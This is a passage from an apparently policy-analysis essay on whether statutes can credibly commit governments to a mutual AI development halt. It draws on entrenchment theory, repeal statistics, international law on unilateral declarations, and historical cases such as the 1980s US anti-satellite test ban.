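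Their first reason for allowing entrenchment is that it helps a legislature make believable commitments, including to other countries. Suppose Congress wants to convince foreign adversaries that it will keep a strong military. It could pass a large budget that later Congresses can cut only by a two-thirds vote, or station troops abroad, where withdrawing them would be politically difficult. A later majority might dislike both but prefer the entrenched budget. The same could be true of an AI halt. If Congress can't entrench the law, it may have to dismantle data centres to be believed, and a later government might well have preferred a two-thirds rule.

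They also find no basis for the rule in the Constitution, which gives Congress its powers without saying how successive Congresses share them. The usual argument is that all legislatures are equal. But if each could bind its successors, Posner and Vermeule answer, they would still be formally equal. Congress already controls the future through sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless a later Congress acts. The Senate's own rules require sixty votes to end debate on most business and carry over from one Congress to the next, so a new majority inherits a restriction it never voted for. (Senate majorities have since got round the sixty-vote rule for nominations, in 2013 and 2017, by reinterpreting it.)

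Most of the objections concern democracy. The legal scholar Julian Eule argued that if today's majority can't change yesterday's decisions, legislation no longer reflects what the majority wants. Levinson and Sachs trace two more objections to Eule and to Roberts and Chemerinsky's *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). One is that later legislatures know more than earlier ones, and the other is that entrenchment would let an extreme or badly motivated majority do lasting damage. Posner and Vermeule reply that we have to weigh, case by case, the harm of ignoring new information against the value of commitment.

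Making a law hard to amend could be a serious drawback in AI policy. A legal limit on computing power may cover the wrong systems within a few years as training methods improve, and Congress would then need to amend it. But a government that just wanted to race again would also say that circumstances had changed. A rival would want Congress to be able to correct the law but not abandon it, and a two-thirds rule would make both harder.

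Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce an entrenched law, and considers their case incoherent without an answer. They do leave this open, arguing only that the later legislature is bound and acts illegally if it passes a contrary statute. The gap would matter to a foreign government because, if no court will strike down the repeal, the entrenching clause makes repeal harder only to the extent that legislators or voters treat the clause as binding.

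Current doctrine is against Posner and Vermeule, but it allows some weaker devices. The National Emergencies Act provides that a later law overrides it only if that law refers to the Act and declares that it overrides it. A majority can still repeal the Act, but in principle cannot do so by accident or through an obscure clause in another bill. Even this limit is contested, since Justice Scalia thought that such requirements do not bind later Congresses. Legislative procedure can also delay repeal. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) lists special hearings, limits on when a bill can be introduced, and supermajorities at intermediate stages, and notes that even opponents of entrenchment would not reject all of these. When Congress puts such procedures in a statute, however, it routinely states that either house may change the procedures that apply to it at any time.

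### Laws that are protected by politics

Many laws last for decades without legal protection from repeal. Vermeule points out in *Adrian Vermeule Reviews "A Republic of Statutes"* that Congress could repeal even the Voting Rights Act by the same procedure and majorities that it needed to pass it. Levinson and Sachs call political protection from repeal "functional entrenchment", and their main example is Social Security, the American public pension system. No rule makes it hard to repeal, but President Roosevelt designed it so that pension recipients would defend it, and they have.

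Levinson and Sachs also imagine a coalition that passes climate legislation and expects to lose power. It could create tradeable emissions permits, so that the firms holding them would lose money if the scheme ended. It could also give wide powers to a sympathetic agency that later politicians would find harder to redirect. An agency can make its policies even harder to reverse by making commitments abroad, as the Federal Reserve did when it agreed with other central banks on minimum capital requirements for banks under the Basel Accords. Undoing those requirements would mean overruling an independent institution and reneging on an international agreement.

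An AI halt would initially be harder to protect from repeal than Social Security. Its benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, which gives voters less reason to defend it than a monthly payment does. The companies that lose by it are few and rich, and can easily organise against it. Driving the opposing industry out of the country, another of Levinson and Sachs's strategies, would weaken domestic opposition but defeat the purpose, because the developers could continue elsewhere. A halt would be more secure if some businesses came to depend on it, such as those that sell permitted AI systems or carry out inspections. That support would take years to develop, and legislators might be tempted to let development resume before then.

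### What a constitutional rule adds

A constitutional amendment avoids the problem that successive legislatures have equal authority. It can still fail to hold, and Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, treats the durability of constitutions as something that needs explaining. Germany recently showed how such a rule works under pressure.

In 2009 Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution, which limited the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP. Changing it takes a two-thirds vote in both the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The rule constrained later governments. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund. A year later the governing coalition collapsed in a dispute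 over the budget and whether to suspend the brake.

In the February 2025 election, the far-right AfD and the Left party together won more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block a constitutional amendment. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were negotiating a coalition, recalled the old Bundestag, which could still sit for a few weeks. They lacked a two-thirds majority there too and needed the Greens, who obtained €100 billion for climate and related investment. On 18 March the outgoing chamber passed the amendment with just over 510 votes, above the 489 needed, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later. The amendment exempted most defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake and allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure.

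The supermajority rule gave more players a veto, and one of them demanded major concessions for its consent. Yet the change took only a few weeks once the largest parties thought Germany's security was at stake. A government that wanted to abandon an AI halt would probably also argue that national security required it. A rival relying on a constitutional halt would have to judge whether a blocking minority would hold out in an emergency, and what concessions it would accept for giving way.

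### What could a Chinese law commit?

Amending China's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the National People's Congress, the same threshold as in Germany. In 2018 the Congress removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The leadership did not have to bargain publicly for votes, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and its agenda. Ordinary laws are even easier to change, because the Congress's Standing Committee, which meets about every two months, can amend most of them and can suspend parts of a law in chosen areas. The committee is not always obedient. In 1999 it rejected a change to the Highway Law by a single vote, though it passed the change six months later. No Chinese court can strike down a national law or its repeal.

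A Chinese halt statute could still be useful. It could bind companies and local officials, with criminal penalties, and put the leadership's position on record in a form that would be embarrassing to reverse. But it could not bind the leadership itself. China already has a statute that ties its own action to what others do, the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which provides for the use of force if Taiwan secedes. People judge that threat by what the leadership wants and what its forces can do, and few judge it by the procedure for amending the law.

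However, a promise can also fail because its maker is unable to carry it out, and a centralised state like China has advantages there. No opposition party can win an election by promising repeal, and no court can suspend the law at a company's request. Elster's objection that legislatures bind other people also has less force, since the same party has governed since 1949 and expects to be in office when the promise falls due. But central control has limits. During the air-pollution campaign that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials could protect a prized AI company in a similar way.

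During Covid, China's government enforced extremely costly restrictions for almost three years, then dropped most of them within a few weeks at the end of 2022. A rival could reasonably expect China to enforce a halt strictly while the leadership supports it, but should not expect the statute to slow a reversal much. In the worked example, almost all of China's exit cost would have to come from outside its legislative process.

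### Can a public promise bind a state internationally?

One outside source is international law, which can hold a state to a promise even if no other state has signed anything. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's (ICJ) *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly several times that the atmospheric tests planned for that summer would be France's last. The ICJ held that these statements had created a legal obligation, so it had nothing left to decide.

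The court looked for a publicly expressed intention to be bound. It did not require another state to accept the promise or give anything in return. It also held that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider. Such a promise goes further than any domestic rule on repeal, because it binds the government that made it and its successors. But the court read such statements narrowly, since they limit a state's freedom of action. France had promised nothing about underground tests and carried on with them.

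In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out in its *Guiding Principles* when a unilateral declaration binds the state that makes it. The declaration must be public, clear and specific, and must show a will to be bound. It must come from someone with authority to commit the state, such as a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The state may not revoke the declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms the declaration sets for revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

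A conditional statute meets some of these tests easily. It is public and written, and its wording is usually more precise than that of a statement at a press conference. The condition should not be an obstacle, since a state can make a promise that lasts only as long as another state does the same. A rival that has dispersed its research teams because of the law also has a strong claim to have relied on it.

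A domestic law is weak evidence that a state intends to bind itself to other states. A legislature that writes "no person may train" is giving orders to people within its own jurisdiction, and everyone knows that it can amend them. The 1992 nuclear testing clause has the same defect, because Congress was restraining the American government and the clause's wording does not mention other states. In its 1986 judgment on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, the ICJ declined to treat a statement by Mali's president as binding, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. The same objection would apply to two states that pass matching halt laws to avoid the trouble of a treaty.

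The statute alone would probably not qualify. The case would be much stronger if the president or foreign minister also notified the other state in writing that the country was committing to keep the restraint in force while the stated condition was met. The legislature could still repeal the law, and domestic courts would apply the repeal, but the country would be breaking an international obligation.

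The rival would have trouble getting a judge to say so. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so each would have to agree to be sued. The injured state could respond by resuming its own programme, but it would probably do that even if the promise had no legal force. The declaration would therefore make the promise harder to abandon mainly because breaking it would damage the state's reputation.

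## How hard is it in practice to repeal or evade a statute?

Courts will seldom stop a legislature from repealing an AI halt, but a government that wants to repeal one still needs the votes. In Britain that usually means a majority in the House of Commons, since the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. In the United States, the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president can each block a repeal. Within the Senate, 41 of the hundred members can block most bills by filibuster, because ending debate takes sixty votes.

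Suppose 62 senators vote for a halt and 38 against. To repeal it later, its opponents need 60 votes, so they have to persuade or replace 22 of its supporters. That is strong protection, but the halt's sponsors also need 60 votes to pass it, and whatever makes a law hard to repeal usually makes it hard to pass. Even controlling both chambers and the presidency gives a party only limited help. Ansolabehere and Palmer compiled the significant acts of Congress from 1789 to 2010 and found that, in the twentieth century, Congresses under unified control passed an average of only four more such acts than other Congresses.

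Sponsors can make a law easier to pass by making it weaker. Scheffler (2024) describes "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. The Act survived, but Congress and the courts removed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they had taken effect. Congress twice postponed one of these, a tax on expensive employer health plans, and repealed it in 2019. A start condition involves a similar tradeoff. It helps a halt pass, but if someone proposes repeal before the rival has acted, nobody will have adapted to the law.

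The sixty-vote rule doesn't apply to budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. Republicans used it in December 2017 to cut the Affordable Care Act's penalty for being uninsured to zero, which left the duty to buy insurance in the statute with nothing to enforce it. Congress probably couldn't use reconciliation to repeal a ban on training AI models, because the procedure is only for budget matters, but it might be able to remove a tax that enforced the ban. Public Citizen's *Congressional Review Act Targets in the 119th Congress* explains that a simple majority in each chamber can also overturn a recent regulation if the president signs the resolution, and senators can't filibuster it. If a halt statute left an agency to set the computing threshold, a new Congress could overturn a recent threshold far more easily than it could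 repeal the statute.

Repeal also takes time that a government would rather spend on something else. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act before they controlled both the presidency and Congress, according to the publisher's summary of Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* (2020). They then spent much of the first seven months of 2017 trying to repeal it. A bill passed the House 217 to 213 in May, but the last version failed in the Senate 49 to 51 in July.

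### How often Congress repeals a major law

Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 in each two-year Congress. Their book gives a later count of 111 for the same period, according to a review by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (Washington Monthly, 2020). By either count, Congress repealed less than one major law a year on average.

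To find out what shortens a law's life, the two researchers used survival analysis, a method that epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with a disease. Ragusa reported in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) that repeal is most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long time in the minority. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it, according to the model. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous ten years, greater unity made no difference. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. It might likewise repeal a halt passed in alarm over an AI accident soon after the alarm subsided.

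The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then drops sharply. Party-line laws are also more likely to be repealed than laws that passed with the same number of votes but had support from both parties, so a rival has reason to look at who voted for a halt as well as how many did.

Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, reports a comparison of five kinds of bill over sixty years, in which repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after allowing for other differences. He suggests that this is partly because a repeal leaves little to bargain over. The sponsors of a new law can adjust it and trade favours until they have a majority, whereas a repeal restores whatever came before. Existing laws also have beneficiaries, and the party that passed a law will defend it to protect its own reputation, even if the law works badly. If the law imposed a halt, that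 party could be a more dependable defender than the beneficiaries.

Ragusa used this reasoning to predict that two of President Biden's laws, one subsidising semiconductor factories and the other clean energy, had a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025. Both sent money to Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked the Speaker not to repeal the energy tax credits "prematurely". The semiconductor law survived, but in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the energy credits through reconciliation, by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House. Only two House Republicans voted against the bill. The money going to Republican districts was not enough to protect these credits once party leaders had decided to cut them and needed only a simple majority.

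*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003, many of which can exist under one law. Programmes were more likely to end or shrink as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when they were created. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that by the study's figures a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of changing form or ending in each of its first ten years. At 4.5% a year, about 63% would last the decade without doing either.

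Even a 4.5% risk each year can be too high for a nervous rival. In the worked example, State B needed to be about 85% sure that A would halt too if B would lose heavily by halting alone. At 4.5% a year, the chance that A's law has survived is 87% after three years and 83% after four, which is below B's threshold. The 4.5% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from spending programmes rather than bans on a valuable technology.

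A government can also keep a law and amend it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. The report on a follow-up project, listed on the grants database Grantome, adds that laws last longer if they are less divisive and less complex. Maltzman and Shipan's result can be consistent with the finding that party-line laws are more exposed, because the two studies measured different things. A compromise may contain many clauses that somebody wants to rewrite, while a party-line law gives the other party a reason to remove it altogether. A rival would have to worry about both amendment and repeal, because an amendment that raised a computing threshold a hundredfold would end a halt as surely as repeal would.

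According to the project's description, people who expect a law to disappear won't invest in complying with it. Developers who expected Congress to repeal a halt would keep their research teams and chips ready. The country could then resume development sooner and would gain more by doing so, which would make repeal more likely.

### Six ways out

The American figures mostly cover formal changes to federal law. The governments in the table also used other methods, and most repealed or evaded their statutes more easily than Abbott did in Australia.

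| Law | Way out | Deciding vote | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian carbon price, passed 2011 | Repeal, July 2014 | Senate, 39 to 32 | 2 years after taking effect |
| UK Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 | Separate election act, October 2019 | Commons, 438 to 20 | 8 years |
| UK aid target, 2015 | Spending below the target from 2021 | Commons, 333 to 298 | Under 6 years |
| US deficit targets, 1985 | Higher targets, September 1987 | House, 230 to 176; Senate, 64 to 34 | 21 months |
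| US sanctions for nuclear tests, 1994 | Exemptions and waivers from July 1998 | Senate, 98 to 0, on the first exemption | 9 weeks after India's first test |
| EU aviation emissions rules, 2008 | Suspension, proposed November 2012 | European Parliament, 577 to 114 | 10 months after taking effect |

Tony Abbott's repeal of the Australian carbon price met the most resistance. Julia Gillard's minority Labor government had passed the law by 74 votes to 72 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 32 in the Senate, after she had told voters there would be no carbon tax. Abbott promised to abolish it and won the September 2013 election. The Senate rejected his repeal in March 2014 and again in July, after new senators had taken their seats, but passed it a week later. The repeal also ended a plan to link the scheme with the European Union's carbon market, which hurt a foreign partner that had relied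 on the law. Abbott's party replaced him in 2015, largely because of poor polls, but his coalition won the next two elections. Most of the tax cuts and pension increases that Labor had introduced as compensation stayed, as did a public bank for clean energy projects, which Abbott had tried to close.

In Britain, Boris Johnson got around the Fixed-term Parliaments Act by having Parliament pass a new law. The 2011 Act set elections five years apart. An early election could follow a vote of no confidence, or the Commons could call one if two-thirds of all its members, 434 out of 650, voted for it. Johnson asked for an early election three times in September and October 2019. Each time more MPs voted for it than against, but never more than 299. On 29 October, the day after his third defeat, he introduced a short bill setting an election for 12 December. It needed only an ordinary majority and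 became law two days later. Labour had by then dropped its opposition, so the bill won the votes of more than two-thirds of the Commons anyway. Johnson won the election with a majority of 80, and Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

British governments have been able to escape the aid target without changing the law. The 2015 Act requires them to spend 0.7% of national income on overseas aid. If they miss the target, a minister must explain why to Parliament, and the Act rules out any other means of holding the government to account. In November 2020 ministers announced a cut to 0.5%. They first said they would change the law, then decided they didn't have to. When the Commons voted in July 2021 on the conditions for returning to 0.7%, 24 Conservatives rebelled, including the former prime minister Theresa May. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government announced a further cut,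 to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence, and it too left the Act in force. A minister resigned over each announcement.

The American deficit law of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, had a much harsher penalty. Passed by 271 votes to 154 in the House and 61 to 31 in the Senate, it required the federal deficit to fall in steps to zero by 1991, with automatic cuts across many programmes if Congress missed a target. In 1986 a modest round of cuts took effect, and the Supreme Court struck down the power the law gave an official to order them. When Congress repaired the law the next year, it also raised the 1988 target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed a balanced budget until 1993. By 1990 even the looser targets would have required cuts of more than $80 billion, and Congress replaced them with limits on spending. The deficit in 1991 was $269 billion. Nobody visibly lost office for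 moving the targets. President George H. W. Bush suffered politically for the 1990 deal, but that was because it raised taxes after he had promised not to.

Unlike the house buyer in Schelling's example, Congress could cancel its own penalty, and it had more reason to do so as the penalty grew.

The sanctions law of 1994 required the United States to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any country that tested a nuclear device, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, and the president could not waive this on his own. President Clinton applied it to India two days after its first test in May 1998, and to Pakistan later that month. Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat, and by mid-July Congress had exempted credit for food sales. In October it let Clinton waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it made the waiver power permanent. George W. Bush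 lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. No senator voted to keep the food sanctions, and it is hard to find any political damage from easing the law.

The European Union suspended part of its aviation emissions rules under pressure from other governments. From January 2012, airlines had to hold permits for the emissions of every flight into or out of an EU airport, including the part outside European airspace. The European Parliament had approved this by 640 votes to 30. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress gave the transport secretary power to forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to exempt flights to and from countries outside Europe while an international body worked on a global scheme. The exemption was meant to be temporary, but the EU kept renewing it, and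 in 2023 extended it to the end of 2026. Flights within Europe stayed under the rules. Environmental groups objected, but no European government visibly suffered for it. This case is a weaker guide to an AI halt than the others, since a rival that had stopped its own programme would press the other state to keep its law.

### A British law that has lasted

The UK Climate Change Act 2008 has done much better. The Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. It set a target of cutting emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050 and requires governments to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets. An independent committee reports to Parliament on progress. Conservative prime ministers held office from 2010 to 2024, and in 2019 one of them, Theresa May, tightened the target to net zero, meaning that any remaining emissions must be balanced by removals. The Commons approved the change without a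 vote.

Unlike the aid target, the Act can be enforced in court. Campaign groups challenged the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the plans were inadequate and ministers had to write new ones. A rival would benefit somewhat from a halt law that let domestic groups sue in the same way, since they could act when foreign governments had no right to.

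In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. May called this a "catastrophic mistake", and the Confederation of British Industry, which represents large employers, defended the Act. The Conservatives are in opposition, so the pledge has not changed the law. The next general election need not take place until 2029. But the pledge has ended the cross-party agreement that protected the Act, and a future majority could repeal the Act with an ordinary bill.

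The UK's Climate Change Act has lasted partly because governments have had little temptation to repeal or evade it. The first carbon budgets were easy to meet because the financial crisis reduced output and power companies moved away from coal. Governments could also put off difficult measures without breaching a distant target, as Rishi Sunak did in 2023 when he moved the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035. A halt on AI development would give governments much less room for delay.

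### Which laws acquire defenders

Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, asks why some celebrated American reforms lasted while others eroded. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, says the book is about reforms made for the general public without the support of powerful interest groups, and often against the interests of some. An AI halt would be such a reform. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it destroys the existing policy subsystem (the settled group of agencies, committees and interests around a policy) and changes the politics that follow.

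Airline deregulation became hard to reverse. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of fares and routes and arranged to abolish the board that had set them, so within a few years no agency was left to bring back the old system. By then airlines had reorganised around hub airports and new competitors had entered, and many airlines would have been worse off if the old system had returned. In 1996 Congress decided to end subsidies for major crops, but it left the farm committees and the farm lobby as they were. When prices fell, farmers asked for help and Congress gave it. Landy and Levin (2016), in *Creating Competitive Markets*, record that the decision was rescinded after a few years.

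A halt could be undone, as the farm reform was, if developers kept their researchers and data centres and used them for permitted work. They would be able to resume the halted work and would have a reason to lobby for it. If the researchers moved into other fields and the data centres were committed to other uses under long contracts, fewer people would gain from repeal.

A statute is also more exposed to repeal when its costs arrive before its benefits. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, the public health insurance programme he signed into law in 1965, and it became a great political success. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to cover catastrophic illness, with a bipartisan House vote of 328 to 72, but it repealed most of the expansion the next year. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* points out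 that this repeal does not fit all of Ragusa's conditions. Better-off pensioners had to pay a new surtax before most of the benefits began, and their protests persuaded the House to vote for repeal by 360 to 66, despite the large majority that had passed the law. A halt with a lapse condition would be exposed in the same way, because its costs also come first.

Prohibition is a harder case for Patashnik's theory. It closed a whole legal industry, as an AI halt might, and a constitutional amendment protected it, yet it lasted only from 1920 to 1933. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, compare it with two other laws that provoked major repeal drives, the Affordable Care Act and a 1947 clause that lets states restrict union membership rules. Only Prohibition was repealed. Its opponents in Congress had argued mainly that nobody could enforce it. People still wanted alcohol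 and illegal sellers supplied it, so closing the breweries did not remove the interests working against the ban. Demand for more capable AI would also survive a halt, although large training runs are harder to hide than stills.

There is also evidence that laws need defenders less than Patashnik supposes. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, a study based mainly on American state referendums, finds no sign that policies create their own support or that people change their minds in response to them. Its data best fit the explanation that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, so nobody gets round to reversing the result. A halt could not rely on this neglect, because companies would always have a reason to raise the subject, and so would any politician who thought the rival was cheating.

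### How much an ordinary statute adds

For a government with a secure majority in a system like Britain's, the legislative steps needed to repeal or evade a statute are fairly easy. Johnson needed eight weeks to get his election, but most of that time passed before he tried an ordinary bill. The first cut to the aid budget took effect about five weeks after ministers announced it. An American government would find it much harder to escape a statute if at least 41 senators were determined to block repeal and the president had no power to waive it. Repeal might then be impossible for years. Without those senators, or with a waiver clause, an American statute would be little harder to escape than a British one.

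The gains that led these governments to abandon their laws were also modest. The first British aid cut saved about £4 billion a year, and the first American exemption protected wheat sales. If an ordinary statute could not stop governments from taking gains of that size, it is unlikely by itself to stop one that expects a decisive lead in AI. Security emergencies put even more pressure on such laws. Mayhew and Yan describe the 1939 drive to repeal the Neutrality Act as a showdown set off by war in Europe. Congress had used the neutrality laws of the 1930s to stop Americans from selling arms to countries at war, and it lifted the embargo nine weeks after the war began.

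A slow repeal can still help a rival by giving it warning. Anyone following the Australian debate had ten months' notice that the carbon price would probably be repealed. With that much notice, a state that had halted its own programme could restart it before the other side got far ahead. A waiver or a quiet breach might give no warning.

These six laws were chosen as examples of failure, so they make statutes look more fragile than they are. Most laws never attract a serious attempt at repeal, and even the Affordable Care Act kept most of its provisions after years of attack. But the laws that survive can make statutes look more durable than they are, since many of them never blocked something a government badly wanted. A rival would want to know how often laws survive once a government has a strong reason to escape them, and neither the count of major repeals nor the survival rate of federal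 programmes measures that.

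## What happened when Congress tied weapons tests to a rival's restraint?

Congress has twice barred the American government from testing a weapon for as long as other countries refrained from testing. In 1985 it banned anti-satellite tests until the Soviet Union resumed its own, and in 1992 it passed the nuclear testing clause. In both cases a president or his departments wanted to hold the tests. The anti-satellite ban kept President Reagan from firing at another satellite, and the Pentagon later cancelled the weapon. The nuclear clause has not barred underground tests since 1998, but the halt it began has continued.

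### A condition the president could meet himself

In the early 1980s the US Air Force was developing a missile to destroy satellites. An F-15 fighter would launch it at high altitude, and a heat-seeking device at its tip would crash into the target. The Soviet Union already had a cruder weapon, which went into orbit, manoeuvred close to a satellite and exploded. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to launch anti-satellite weapons as long as other countries kept theirs out of space, but his promise was not written into law.

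Congress first responded with a rule that left the decision to Reagan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Turns to Air Defenses*, the Air Force could spend nothing on a test against a target in space until March 1985, and after that only if Reagan certified that the test met the law's requirements. The law also capped such tests at three. A White House official told the paper that Congress wanted to slow the tests to give American and Soviet negotiators a chance to limit the weapons.

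Reagan sent his certification on 20 August 1985. The White House (1985) listed four findings:

- The United States was trying in good faith to negotiate the strictest possible limits consistent with its national security.
- Testing was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm" to that security.
- Testing would not do irreversible damage to the prospects for negotiations.
- Testing was consistent with the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

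In the same statement, the administration said that a comprehensive ban would be neither verifiable nor in the national interest, and that it had found no other new limits it could accept. Reagan could certify his good faith while rejecting every limit considered so far because the law required only his own judgement of his policy.

A group that included Representative George Brown and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued unsuccessfully to stop the test, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Pentagon lawyers did postpone it by at least a day to comply with the law's 15-day waiting period. On 13 September, 24 days after the certification, the missile destroyed an ageing American satellite. The Soviet news agency Tass had warned that Moscow would consider itself free of its own promise if the test went ahead, according to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1985), but the Soviet Union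 did not resume testing.

### A ban that named the Soviet Union

Three months later Congress replaced the rule with a much stricter one. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-190 Joint Resolution* (1985) cut off all money for testing the weapon against "an object in space" until Reagan certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test with a "dedicated" anti-satellite weapon after 3 October 1985.

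Reagan still had to certify that a condition was met, but the condition now concerned Soviet actions, so he could no longer satisfy it by describing his own intentions. A false claim would have been easy to challenge because a Soviet interception in orbit was hard to hide.

The word "dedicated" protected the ban from disputes over equipment with more than one use. The administration argued that the anti-missile interceptors around Moscow could also hit satellites, and that two Soviet lasers might be able to damage them. Testing either in its main role would not have ended the American restraint. But this also meant the Soviet Union could keep improving such equipment while the ban remained in force.

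Reagan opposed the ban but signed it because it was one section of a law that funded much of the government, and a veto would have put all that spending at risk. The ban appears a few lines away from rules on foreign-made mortars and alcohol sales on military bases.

The section had no end date, but people at the time treated it as lasting for the 1986 fiscal year, which is how American law usually treats conditions in an annual spending act. Congress then renewed it twice. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1987* (1986) barred the defence secretary from using any money to carry out the test, and counted only Soviet tests held after its enactment. That ban expired on 1 October 1987. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), enacted on 4 December, included a section headed as a one-year moratorium, which specified the missile launched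 from an F-15. The Air Force held no test in the nine weeks between the two bans.

In August 1986 the Democratic House put the ban into its defence bill, while the Republican Senate left it out. The final law included it. The ban expired every year, so its opponents only had to block a renewal, but the House had unusual bargaining power because the weapon also needed new money every year. If the two chambers had failed to agree on a defence budget, the ban might have lapsed, but the programme's funding would have been at risk too.

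### Shooting at stars

The Air Force soon found a legal way to keep testing. It planned to fire the missile at a star, Gordon reported in The New York Times (*Air Force to Test a Weapon in Space*, 1986). Officials reasoned that the missile would home in on the star's heat and not on a man-made object. A star is an object in space on any ordinary reading, so their argument relied on what Congress must have meant. They also cited as precedent that the Air Force had fired at a star under the earlier rule.

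Norman Dicks, a Democratic congressman who had helped to draft the ban, thought the Air Force might be in "technical compliance" but worried that it was evading the law's intention. Another Democrat, Les AuCoin, compared the plan to "batting practice without a ball" and suggested that it might be meant to provoke the Soviet Union into ending its own halt. A Soviet test would have lifted the American ban, so an administration that disliked the ban had something to gain from provoking one. There is no proof that this was the Air Force's aim, but any ban that lapses when a rival tests creates the same incentive.

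The first shot at a star under the ban was on 22 August 1986, and a second followed in September. Congress had not anticipated such tests, but they were a poor substitute for hitting a satellite. They were of some technical use to the Pentagon because they showed how the heat sensor performed at low altitudes, where the warmth of the atmosphere could interfere. But an official told Gordon that if Congress renewed the ban, "you begin to run out of useful tests to do". The Pentagon had also put two targets into orbit in December 1985, just before the ban passed, and stood to lose the $20 million it had spent on them. Critics suspected that it had launched them to put pressure on Congress.

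The loophole therefore let the Air Force keep its team and equipment working but did not give it a proven weapon. *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (White House, 1987) acknowledged this when it asked Congress for relief. The missile had hit only one target in space, and the government could not be confident in it without more tests of that kind.

### How the two governments saw the bargain

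Moscow treated the American ban as half of a mutual restraint. In April 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*, the official Soviet press agency Novosti warned that the Soviet Union would have to end its own halt in testing if the United States tested against a target in space. Novosti called attempts to get Congress to lift the ban an effort to spread the arms race. The threat covered the same kind of test that Congress had forbidden, so the shots at stars did not trigger it. But Moscow had not carried out a similar threat in 1985, which gave Washington some reason to doubt this one.

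Reagan thought the bargain was one-sided. In a 1987 paper, he argued that the Soviet Union could stop testing because it already had a working weapon. It would probably refrain for as long as doing so served its purposes "by tying our hands", and could resume whenever it liked. The objection was serious because the ban depended on what the two countries were testing, not on what they already had, so a matching halt left the Soviet Union with the only operational system. Any halt that begins while one side is ahead has this problem, and the side that is behind has more reason to want to end it.

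The Pentagon planned three tests against targets for 1988, but Congress, where Democrats had controlled both chambers since January 1987, renewed the ban. The Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* attributes the cancellation to arms control politics, cost overruns and technical faults. PLRC reports that the estimated cost had risen more than tenfold. The Air Force had originally scheduled twelve tests but held five, only one of them against a satellite. It had hoped to have the first missiles ready in 1987, with a force of over 100 to follow.

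In the early 1990s, Congress barred the military from firing a powerful ground-based laser at satellites. The restriction lapsed in 1995, and in October 1997 the Army fired the laser at an American satellite.

### Writing the nuclear clause

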